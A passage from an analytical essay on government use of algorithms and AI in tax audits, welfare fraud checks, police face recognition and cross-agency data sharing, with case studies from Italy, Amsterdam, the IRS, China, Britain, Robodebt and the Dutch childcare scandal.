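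Battaglini and colleagues calculated this from past records, using the tax authority's actual choices as the benchmark. They did not run an experiment, and no Italian inspector audited anyone because of the calculation. The algorithm learned from audits that human officials had selected. The method is designed to account for this, but how well it does so depends on statistical assumptions rather than on a random comparison group.

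To produce a 39% gain, the replacement audits must find far more than the average audit. If 1,000 audits find an average of $100 each, the total is $100,000. Replacing 100 of them must add $39,000, so the replacements must find an average of at least $390 each, almost four times the original average, even if the audits they replace found nothing. That is possible if a small number of people do most of the evading, but the gain then depends on a few very productive cases. A tax authority could not expect to get five times the gain by replacing half its audits.

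The Senegalese experience suggests one way the estimate could be too high. Suppose Italian inspectors completed every audit on their old list but only 83% of the replacements. The gain would drop from 39% to about 32%, which is still large. Eliminating it would take a bigger failure, such as audits that repeatedly find much less than the model predicts. An authority could test for this fairly cheaply by letting the algorithm choose a random tenth of next year's audits.

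Hit rates can also overstate the gain. The International Growth Centre reports that a customs algorithm in Paraguay raised the share of inspected shipments found to be fraudulent from 18% to 73%, while cutting full inspections by about 70%. Where officials used to inspect 100 shipments and find 18 frauds, they would now inspect 30 and find about 22. The number of frauds detected therefore rises by only about a fifth, although the hit rate quadruples. The larger benefits are shorter waits for honest importers and more time for inspectors to do other work. Whether the state gains capacity depends on how inspectors use that time.

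### Amsterdam's Smart Check

For welfare offices, preventing errors includes not accusing the wrong people. A false flag on a tax return may lead to an audit, but on a welfare application it can delay the money someone needs for food and rent. Amsterdam tried to build a system that would avoid wrongly flagging applicants, as MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported in a joint investigation in 2025.

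The system, called Smart Check, scored new welfare applications and recommended which ones to investigate, a choice caseworkers had been making themselves. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and any earlier benefit claims, and left out sensitive ones such as nationality and gender. The city also consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients. The council's members objected to the project.

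Although the model did not use nationality, it wrongly flagged applicants of foreign nationality more often than Dutch ones in tests on past data. The developers then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence on the model and others less. This largely removed the difference in the tests.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city dropped the project that November.

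A correction that works on last year's applicants may not work on this year's, because the mix of people and their circumstances change. The trial was also small for measuring fairness. If the true rate of wrong flags in a group of 200 applicants is 10%, chance alone will typically move the measured rate about two percentage points in either direction. Some of the reversal may therefore have been due to chance, but the city could not reasonably put the system into full use on the hope that it was.

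One failed pilot does not show that a fair and useful model is impossible, and the caseworkers' decisions may have been biased too. But the city learned of the problem after a limited trial, before the software had scored every applicant for years. It did so because it had decided in advance to measure who was wrongly flagged, and because its politicians were willing to give up a project they had put a lot of effort into.

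### What remains after a trial

In *Which tax audits should be increased?*, Spinelli, Berta and Santoro (2025) matched audited Italian taxpayers with similar unaudited ones and found that an audit improved people's later tax reports in the short run. Almost all of the improvement came from people reporting lower costs, and its size varied by sector and type of audit. A tax office that counts only the money from the audit itself will therefore undervalue some audits.

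To choose whom to audit, Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, use Pakistani income-tax returns to estimate separately how much revenue auditing each taxpayer would recover immediately, how it would affect the tax they pay in later years, and how much it would cost the administration. Including the later payments can change which taxpayers rank highest. Suppose auditing one shop recovers $10,000 and changes nothing afterwards, while auditing another recovers $6,000 and leads its owner to pay $2,000 more in each of the next four years. If the audits cost the same, a model trained only on immediate recoveries would rank the first shop higher, although auditing the second would raise $4,000 more in total (ignoring interest).

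Pakistan made this kind of research possible by assigning audits completely at random in some years. Without random audits, an agency may after a few years be training its model largely on the model's own past choices. Random audits find less evasion than well-chosen ones, but an agency that wants to keep its capacity has to keep auditing some people who are probably honest.

Evaders can also learn to avoid detection. Carrillo and colleagues found that fake transactions in Ecuador tended to be in round numbers, at the end of the tax year or just below the thresholds of the financial system. A model could use all of these patterns, but a seller of fake invoices could easily avoid them by writing $9,463 instead of $10,000 and dating the invoice in May. A model that performs very well in its first year may therefore do much worse in its third. To keep up, the agency needs staff who can notice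 the decline and rebuild the model, or it must depend on a supplier to do so.

Automation can also remove useful knowledge from an office. In an experiment at a Peruvian environmental enforcement agency, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) found that automated assignment of cases to analysts reduced the share finished on time by five percentage points. Managers had been giving the complicated cases to experienced analysts, and the software ended that practice. Merely suggesting a completion date for each case raised the share finished on time by about four points, because it did not override the managers' judgement.

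Better predictions did not create lasting capacity by themselves in any of these cases. Agencies also had to act on the flags, recover the money, notice when the model deteriorated and keep enough experienced staff to repeat the work the next year. Where an agency already does these things well, as Italy's may, better predictions could help a great deal. Elsewhere, a government might gain more from a clear procedure for cancelling a registration than from a more accurate model.

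### An agent that builds fraud cases

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is now trying AI to help staff process cases already flagged as potential fraud, the stage where the Indian department got stuck. Jim Clifford, an official in the IRS's Taxpayer Service Division, described the pilot at a conference on 13 November 2026. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports his remarks and a further interview.

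The IRS already uses machine learning to find anomalies in tax returns, then compares the unusual returns with other data to check for a high risk of identity theft or fraud. The new agent would then organise correspondence with the taxpayer, read and summarise the pages the taxpayer sends in, and "build a case". An employee would receive the file when it was ready for a decision. Clifford said that a human would always make the judgements.

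Clifford gave no date for full deployment and said the IRS would extend the tool to other areas "once it's tested and proven to be successful". The tool therefore has no measured effect yet on how long a case takes, how much money is recovered or how many honest people have their refunds held up.

He did say that the IRS is "99% accurate" at stopping attempted refund fraud through identity theft. This figure describes its present defences, not the agent, and could be the share of fraudulent claims that the IRS stops or the share of all returns that it classifies correctly. The second would be much less impressive, because if one return in 100 were fraudulent, a program that approved every return would also be 99% accurate. Neither version measures how likely the IRS is to hold up an honest taxpayer's refund by mistake.

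The agent may also replace lost capacity rather than add to it. Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, reports that the IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and that its headcount has barely changed since, despite more than 4,000 hires. Suppose the fraud teams also shrank by a quarter, and clerical work used to take a quarter of the time on each case. An agent that did all of the clerical work perfectly would only bring the number of cases back to where it was before the cuts. If clerical work took half of the time, the smaller teams could handle 50% more cases than before the cuts. It would matter which cases those were, because American tax audits already fall disproportionately on Black taxpayers.

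Evidence from other language tools in tax offices is no more conclusive. Britain's tax authority has a digital assistant that recorded 5.48 million interactions in 2024–25, according to the International Growth Centre, but that figure doesn't show how many people got a correct answer or how many gave up and telephoned. The IRS would need good records to produce better evidence, and Bracken (2026) reported in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that its inspector general has found inconsistencies in how the agency tracks data-quality checks on high-impact models.

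An AI summary that saves an employee time may also make the decision harder to check. Kerry Thornhill, in Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), imagines a woman whose tax return the IRS holds for an identity check. She explains that she has moved and encloses a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. In its summary, the AI agent records only that she provided address documents. An employee with a long queue reads the summary and keeps the hold in place. The woman cannot tell whether anyone saw her employer's letter.

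The obvious safeguard is to give the employee the original pages along with the summary and to keep both for any appeal. But the agent saves much less work if the employee reads every page, and if the employee relies on the summary instead, the software has largely settled the case before a person signs the decision.

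## Police AI and political control

People often aren't told when the police watch them. A taxpayer whose refund the IRS is holding at least gets a letter, so she knows there is a problem even if she can't see how an AI agent summarised her evidence. But when a camera compares a woman's face with a list of suspects, or an official looks up her address in a tax record, she has no decision to appeal against unless somebody then stops her. She might learn from a public register of algorithms that the system exists, but not that it scanned her.

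This secrecy is often justified, since warning a suspect would ruin many investigations. A law can require notice afterwards, as American wiretapping law generally does. Without such notice, an appeal, the usual remedy for a wrong tax bill or benefit refusal, does little against surveillance. Police handle protests as well as crime, and software that finds a burglar can also find the organiser of a march. The most direct evidence on whether such software weakens the political limits on a government comes from China, where the courts are not independent of the ruling party.

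### Face recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examine whether local Chinese governments buy face recognition in response to unrest, and whether it reduces unrest. They matched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 against a list of 7,837 face-recognition companies, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public-security bodies. One of these, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, called for a system covering at least 30 million people. They took their data on unrest, 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020, from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports.

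After local unrest, public-security agencies bought more face recognition, mostly in the following quarter, and more high-resolution cameras. But a booming city might have both more protests and more money for police technology, so Beraja and colleagues used weather to isolate the effect of unrest. Heavy rain can keep people off the streets, but it gives the police no obvious reason to buy software three months later. The researchers used 18 weather measures to predict unrest in each prefecture (a unit of local government below the province), and the predicted unrest led to a similar increase in purchases. The method would fail if weather affected purchases in some other way, for example if floods drained local budgets.

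Measuring the effect on later protest is harder because the places that expect trouble buy the most equipment. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually brings people out, and found that it increased protest less where the police had more face recognition. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose such weather raises the number of protests from 2 to 3 where the police have little face recognition, but only from 2 to 2.4 where they have a lot. The technology is then estimated to have prevented 0.6 protests. Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so it is less likely that richer or more modern places were simply calmer.

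This is good evidence that the purchases suppressed the kind of unrest that gets into the news, but weaker evidence about street protests, because only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. Another 45% were threats, such as threats of a boycott, and the rest were demands. Censorship could also distort the count, although Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and they found very similar levels of unrest in other sources. Since the police bought cameras along with the software, the effect may come from the combination. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

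Agencies that bought more face recognition later hired fewer police officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. If this continued, there would be fewer officers who could refuse an order, a risk that worries both Forethought and Kulveit et al.

Companies also gained from police contracts. Beraja and colleagues found that firms that won their first police contract in a place with above-median unrest in the previous quarter had produced about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these products were for commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. Contracts from other public bodies in the same places had a smaller effect, and firms without contracts suffered no detectable harm. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite that has defeated society loses its reason to invest in capacity. But companies that also sell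 to shops and foreign buyers have a reason to keep improving the technology even after the protests stop.

### Arrests in place of public services

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) studies how better information affects the rest of government. A dictatorship that fears an uprising can spend money on services that keep most people fairly content, or it can arrest the few people likely to organise one. Arrests work only if it knows who those people are, and citizens hide their opinions from a government that might punish them. Services reach everybody. They won't win over the most determined opponents, but they keep moderate ones from joining an uprising, which leaves the determined ones with few people to lead.

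A simplified example shows how surveillance could change a government's choice between services and policing. Suppose the services that keep a county quiet cost $1 million, a police operation against the organisers costs $300,000, and an uprising would cost the government $2 million. If the police find the organisers with probability p, and an uprising follows when they don't, the expected cost of relying on the police is $300,000 + (1 − p) × $2 million. This is less than $1 million when p is above 65%. If surveillance raised p from 40% to 60%, services would still be cheaper, but at 70% it would be cheaper to cut them and arrest the organisers.

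Xu tested the idea on the Golden Shield Project, a digital surveillance system that China's central government approved in 2001. Its first phase built population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and its second added street cameras. Counties finished the project at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had finished with changes over the same years in counties that had not (difference-in-differences). Public-security spending and arrests of political activists rose after a county finished, while welfare provision, agricultural investment and other public goods fell.

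The ministry did not choose the order of the counties at random, so places where it expected trouble may have come first. Xu used several statistical methods to allow for this, including matching similar counties, but these can adjust only for differences recorded in the data. Much of the system also predates modern AI. Xu's study is still about the closest existing test of Kulveit and colleagues' argument that governments look after the people they need. The counties seem to have relied a little less on their citizens' goodwill, rather than on their work, and to have spent less on securing that goodwill.

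Later research suggests that digital surveillance meets less resistance than older methods. Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022) describes experiments by Xu in which both digital surveillance and surveillance by people deterred political participation. Because cameras and software intrude less obviously than an informer, Xu expects them to spread without much opposition. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025), Chen and Zhan surveyed over 2,000 people about four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with street cameras. They argue that the public's reaction depends partly on whether people realise the state intends to control them. Surveys like these have a weakness in China, where people may be guarded when a researcher asks about surveillance.

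The effects may also wear off. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan find that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that this effect weakens as they get used to it and learn what they can get away with. If the effect on protest fades in the same way, some of the drop in unrest that Beraja and colleagues measured up to 2020 could have been temporary.

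*AI-tocracy* and Xu's study show how a government can use this technology when nobody outside the ruling party can stop it. They cannot show what would happen in a country with independent courts, because no Chinese county has such courts to provide a comparison. A court might have blocked the contracts or released the activists, or it might have approved everything. Voters might also have removed the officials who cut welfare.

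### Two British lawsuits

British police use *live face recognition*, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. When the software finds a close enough match, it alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person. Police forces introduced the technology under their general powers, without a specific law.

Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police over its facial recognition pilot after the cameras were used near him in December 2017 and March 2018. He won in the Court of Appeal in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), which Tomlinson (2020), in *Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable*, calls the first successful legal challenge to the technology. The court found that the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law" because the force had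 no clear rules on whom it could put on a watchlist or where it could use the cameras. The force had also not properly assessed the privacy risks or met its legal duty to consider equality. Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) calls the result a narrow victory, on three of five grounds. Police forces could continue using the technology if they wrote better rules.

The next big case involved London's Metropolitan Police (the Met). In February 2024, its software matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. That May, he and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued the Met. The Met rewrote its policy by September and later paid Thompson a settlement.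 The lawsuit may have contributed to the policy change, but the Met had decided to review its policy in March, before the claim began.

Thompson and Carlo then challenged the new policy and lost. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), two High Court judges held that the policy constrains officers clearly enough. It allows the Met to use the cameras only in crime hotspots or places where people have gone missing, to protect major events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. Senior officers must authorise each use and consider whether it will discourage lawful protest.

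The Met won on the narrow question of whether its rules for face recognition were clear. Holgate and Farbey (2026), who heard the case, stress that the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and that the court did not rule on whether face recognition is a good idea. The claimants also did not bring a separate equality claim. The judges refused to admit a professor's analysis of how much of London the policy covers, because it did not bear on whether the rules were clear. William Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The ruling does not settle, for example, whether the policy allows the police to scan too many people.

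Thompson had a case because officers stopped him. The system immediately deletes the biometric data of people who don't match, which protects their privacy but also leaves them with no basis for a complaint. Carlo, who runs an organisation that attends deployments and tracks the policy, could bring a claim on broader grounds. Without a group like hers, a court might hear only from people the software had misidentified.

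### What the cameras find

After the 2026 judgment, the Metropolitan Police reported in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that the technology had led to more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, and that police had charged or cautioned more than 1,400 people. Over three million faces had passed the cameras in the previous year, with 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest.

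Results vary a good deal from place to place. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* gives figures for Westminster. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) gives figures for a pilot in Croydon, south London, where the Metropolitan Police fixed the cameras to lampposts instead of vans. The other figures come from two deployment logs, the Met's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) and Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026).

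| Place and period | Deployments | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westminster, 2025 | 34 | over 1,000,000 | 147 | about 6,800 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 24 | over 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 |
| Four London high streets and centres, 6–8 January 2026 | 4 | 60,990 | 15 | about 4,100 |
| Central Manchester, 19 December 2025 to 9 January 2026 | 4 | 73,718 | 13 | about 5,700 |

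A trial on London's railways did much worse. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the rail police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The technology produced one false match and did not lead directly to any arrests.

The software rarely makes a false match. The Met's watchlists in January 2026 listed about 16,800 people. If they were that long throughout the previous year, the software made around 50 billion comparisons and raised one false alert for every four billion. Police also need to know what share of alerts are wrong. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the Met made 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 and the system falsely flagged ten people. If every arrest followed an alert, at most about one alert in a hundred was false. In the hypothetical benefit office, by contrast,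 three in four flags were for people who had done nothing wrong.

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. Ten is a small sample, and the areas where the Met uses the cameras may have a different ethnic mix from London as a whole. But even if half the people passing the cameras had been Black, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about 5% of the time. The Met replies that the National Physical Laboratory, which tests measuring equipment, found the system balanced by ethnicity and gender at the settings the Met uses. A laboratory test covers far more than ten faces but doesn't reproduce the lighting and crowds of a particular high street, so the Met should keep publishing false alert figures by ethnicity.

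A person who is correctly matched may have done nothing wrong that day. Officers took no action on 14 of the 33 alerts in the four January deployments in London. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching the restrictions on them. The other 79 stops, which the police would say were part of the job, led to no arrest and aren't counted in a false-alert rate.

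The cameras' effect on crime is less certain than the number of arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests took about 100 hours, so the cameras were running for roughly 2% of the six months. Arresting 173 wanted people could have reduced crime even when the cameras were off, and seeing the cameras could have deterred others. But crime may have been falling anyway. The Met would have to compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras, preferably chosen at random, to find out.

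The British figures can show that the police are catching more wanted people, but none of them measures political control. Carlo told the High Court that cameras at demonstrations discourage people from attending. The judges accepted that this could affect the rights to free expression and assembly, but they excluded or gave no weight to much of Carlo's evidence, partly because it was opinion. Researchers could test whether cameras keep people from protesting by comparing turnout at similar demonstrations with and without announced cameras, but no one has done so yet.

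### The police case

Without face recognition, police usually rely on officers with a description or a photograph, and nobody can memorise 16,800 faces. Officers looking for a wanted man stop people who look roughly like him, and their memories and prejudices affect whom they pick. The Met argues that its software is more accurate and saves officers' time, and that a trained officer still reviews every alert. About two-thirds of the arrests since 2024 had led to a charge or caution when it published its figures, and 24% of the arrests were for offences against women and girls. More than 100 of the people arrested were sex offenders. Doing without the cameras would have a serious drawback for the victims, because suspects might walk past officers unnoticed.

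Face recognition can also limit an officer's discretion. A watchlist with written criteria gives a better reason for a stop than a feeling that someone looks suspicious, and the High Court called the Met's chain of command "a far cry" from an officer's hunch. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, says around 80% of Londoners support the technology and warns Parliament against over-regulating it.

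Some of that discretion has moved to senior officers, who now decide who belongs on the list, where the cameras go and how close a match must be. Thompson's case also suggests that human review is an imperfect safeguard, since officers detained him even though they doubted the match. Still, a court can read a written policy and an auditor can count the alerts.

### A British law still to come

Britain still has no specific law on police face recognition. Police must follow human rights, data-protection and equality law, along with their own force's policy. Big Brother Watch complains in *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology has spread among police forces and private companies despite this gap. The government now accepts that a law is needed. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published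 on 4 November, proposes an independent watchdog, a binding code of practice and independent tests for bias. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology.

The law would also restrict the cameras to places where officers believe wanted people could be present. Depending on the wording, that might rule out few places, because with 16,800 people on a watchlist, an officer could plausibly believe that one of them might be in almost any busy part of London.

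William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November but asked for much more detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality and whether the watchdog will have enough money. More than six years after the Bridges judgment, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules.

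Police are already expanding their use of live face recognition. The Met planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, and the government has spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans in England and Wales. The purpose is widening too. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes government documents that provide for the technology's use in administrative immigration enforcement, which need not involve any crime. The3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, warns that mistakes in immigration records could lead officers to the wrong people. More accurate face recognition would not prevent this, because the camera would correctly recognise someone whom the Home Office had wrongly listed.

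### American tax records and deportation

The most important change in the United States since 2025 has been in how officials use records the government already held. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to share unclassified data with each other, in the name of stopping waste and fraud. In April the Treasury agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the deportation agency, the addresses of certain people it was pursuing. ICE asked about roughly 1.28 million people that summer, and in August the Treasury's tax agency, the IRS, handed over about 47,000 addresses. Officials who run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, also began giving members' data to immigration authorities.

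This data matching makes AI more useful, though it is not AI itself. A system that ranks people for deportation is of little use without their current addresses. In April 2025, ICE gave the data-analysis company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for software to help select and track people for removal. James Scott's point about legibility, that information a state gathers for one purpose can serve another, applies almost exactly. Immigrants without legal status had filed tax returns under a law that makes those returns confidential, with exceptions that include some criminal investigations.

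By the end of February 2026, courts had ruled differently on the IRS's sharing of taxpayers' addresses with ICE. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, a federal judge in Washington refused in May 2025 to block the agreement to share them, and an appeals court upheld that refusal in February 2026. But in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*, which concerned how the IRS had carried out the agreement, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly suspended the sharing in November 2025. The law required ICE to supply an address for each person before the IRS could disclose the one it held. In February 2026 the judge found that the IRS had broken this rule about 42,695 times. That month a judge in Massachusetts also barred immigration officials from using the addresses they had received.

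In August 2025, a judge in San Francisco blocked the use of Medicaid data from the states that had sued. In December he ruled that immigration officials could have basic details such as addresses, but not medical records. All these decisions were interim, and higher courts could change them. As of the end of February 2026, some of the Medicaid sharing could go ahead, but the tax sharing was suspended, although the appeals court had found no clear fault in the agreement itself.

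Kollar-Kotelly suspended the tax sharing about three and a half months after the IRS sent the addresses, which is fast for litigation. But the IRS had sent all 47,000 at once, and a court can't make an official forget an address or easily undo a deportation. Taxpayer groups, unions and immigrant organisations brought the tax cases, since the people on the list had little way of knowing they were on it. The IRS broke an old and rather technical rule about which address an agency must supply in its request. The rule mattered because it required ICE to show that it already knew something about each person, which is difficult for a million people at a time.

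Immigrants may stop filing tax returns or enrolling in health insurance in response. The IRS would then collect less money and hold fewer current addresses, and its loss of capacity would partly offset ICE's gain.

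## How long it took to stop unlawful automated debt and fraud decisions

A judge suspended the IRS's sharing of addresses within four months. Three systems that accused people of owing money or committing fraud ran for much longer: Robodebt in Australia, the fraud checks on childcare benefit in the Netherlands, and MiDAS, an unemployment system in the US state of Michigan. Inquiries, audits and lawsuits have since uncovered enough internal documents to date most of the steps in each case, estimate the oversight lag, and see which steps took longest.

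### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared the income that benefit claimants declared with the income that employers reported to the tax office. When the two differed, a compliance officer checked the file and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way. According to the overview of the Royal Commission's report (reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023), the department set out in 2015 to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from just three tax years through the Robodebt scheme. It could attempt this only by taking officers out of most cases. Claimants were told to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, which was often the whole year, and treated the average as the claimant's income in each fortnight.

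Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, so averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits with no income, which she correctly declares. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the software divides this by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight.

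The size of the resulting debt depends on the benefit rules. In a simplified version, a claimant receives A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 in that fortnight.

| | Income per fortnight on benefit | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit due over 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$0 | A$600 | A$7,800 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$200 | A$2,600 |

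The department would demand the difference of A$5,200 from the woman, who owes nothing, and the 10% penalty it often added would bring the bill to A$5,720. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

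In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefit laws, advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with those laws. Human Services had also tested the method. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) reports that just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand. Officials avoided both problems by leaving averaging out of the proposal that went to Cabinet ministers in March 2015 and by stating that the way the department assessed income would not change.

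The 2015 pilots were another warning, because only about 40% of claimants made contact and the department could expect to use averaging for most of the rest. It went ahead, and in September 2016 it began sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Claimants had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

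The flaw was public knowledge by January 2017. The press had reported many demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, had explained the averaging error in a letter to the minister. The Royal Commission considers that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. By 27 January, the online system had raised debts calculated by averaging against 99,404 people. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, estimates that about 433,000 people eventually received illegitimate debts. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure leaves out a manual phase of the scheme, but most of the victims probably received their debts after the flaw became public.

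### Two and a half years of good advice

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation in January 2017, and the department paused the online system to make improvements. Officials at Social Services at first withheld the 2014 legal advice. When the Ombudsman's staff pressed for it, the officials sent it with a false explanation that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. They also sent a new opinion in which one of the lawyers who wrote the 2014 advice said averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. The department then resumed the online system, and ministers cited the report to defend the scheme against critics for the next two years.

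The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears individual benefit appeals, got the law right. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why Robodebt was unlawful, according to a minister in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that, overall, the tribunal was dissatisfied with averaged debts in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114.

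These decisions had little effect beyond the individual cases. When a person won, the department recalculated their debt but kept averaging everyone else's income. It didn't appeal, because an appeal would have taken the question to a higher level of the tribunal. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants couldn't cite them. The 545 decisions also amount to only about one for every 800 people with an illegitimate debt.

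In June 2018 a minister approved a proposal to stop people with Robodebt debts from leaving the country, commenting, "We can go harder with this measure." That August an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, told the Department of Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department paid the firm but never asked for a final version.

Two lawsuits finally stopped averaging. When Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court in February 2019, government lawyers advised that she was likely to win. The department recalculated her debt to zero, which removed her reason to continue. A government can often end a test case this way without changing the practice being challenged. But the lawyers also recommended seeking advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions, and preparing that request took five months. Deanna Amato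 filed a second case in June. On 24 September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady pay. The minister learned of the advice five weeks later, and on 19 November 2019 he announced that the department would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. The government settled Amato's case soon afterwards and accepted a court declaration that the method was invalid.

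Refunds came fairly quickly after that, but compensation for the harm has taken far longer. From 2020 the government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled other debts. A first class-action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022, and the lawyers later reopened it. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* page. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, which averages A$3,800 each. The first fixed payments were due between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the first pilots. The government has also promised to exempt the money from tax and income tests, so that it doesn't reduce anyone's benefits.

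Officials have faced few consequences. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people and referred nobody for prosecution, because the most important admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

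### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive an advance towards the cost of childcare and settle the difference with the tax authority later. From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk, and staff investigated those with high scores. One factor in the model was whether the applicant was Dutch. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (Dutch News, 2024) reports that a parliamentary inquiry found the authorities had treated dual nationality as a risk factor and accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

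The software selected people for investigation, but the size of their debts came from the tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law. If childcare cost €12,000 a year and the state advanced €10,000, a mother had to pay the remaining €2,000 herself. If she could prove she had paid only €1,800, she had to return the whole €10,000. A parliamentary committee that examined the scandal in 2020 found that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could set off a fraud investigation, the Associated Press reported.

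Here too a government lawyer was among the first to object. In a memo of March 2017, Sandra Palmen of the tax authority advised that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and the public learned of it only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 of the families, called their treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. Unlike the Australian Ombudsman, he had reached the right conclusion, but he couldn't order anyone to pay.

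For years, the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law, so a parent who appealed would usually lose however small her mistake. Meanwhile, reporters at Trouw and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept obtaining documents and asking about individual families. In October 2019 the Council of State reversed itself and ruled that the authority could reduce a parent's debt in proportion to what she had failed to pay. The junior minister responsible resigned that December.

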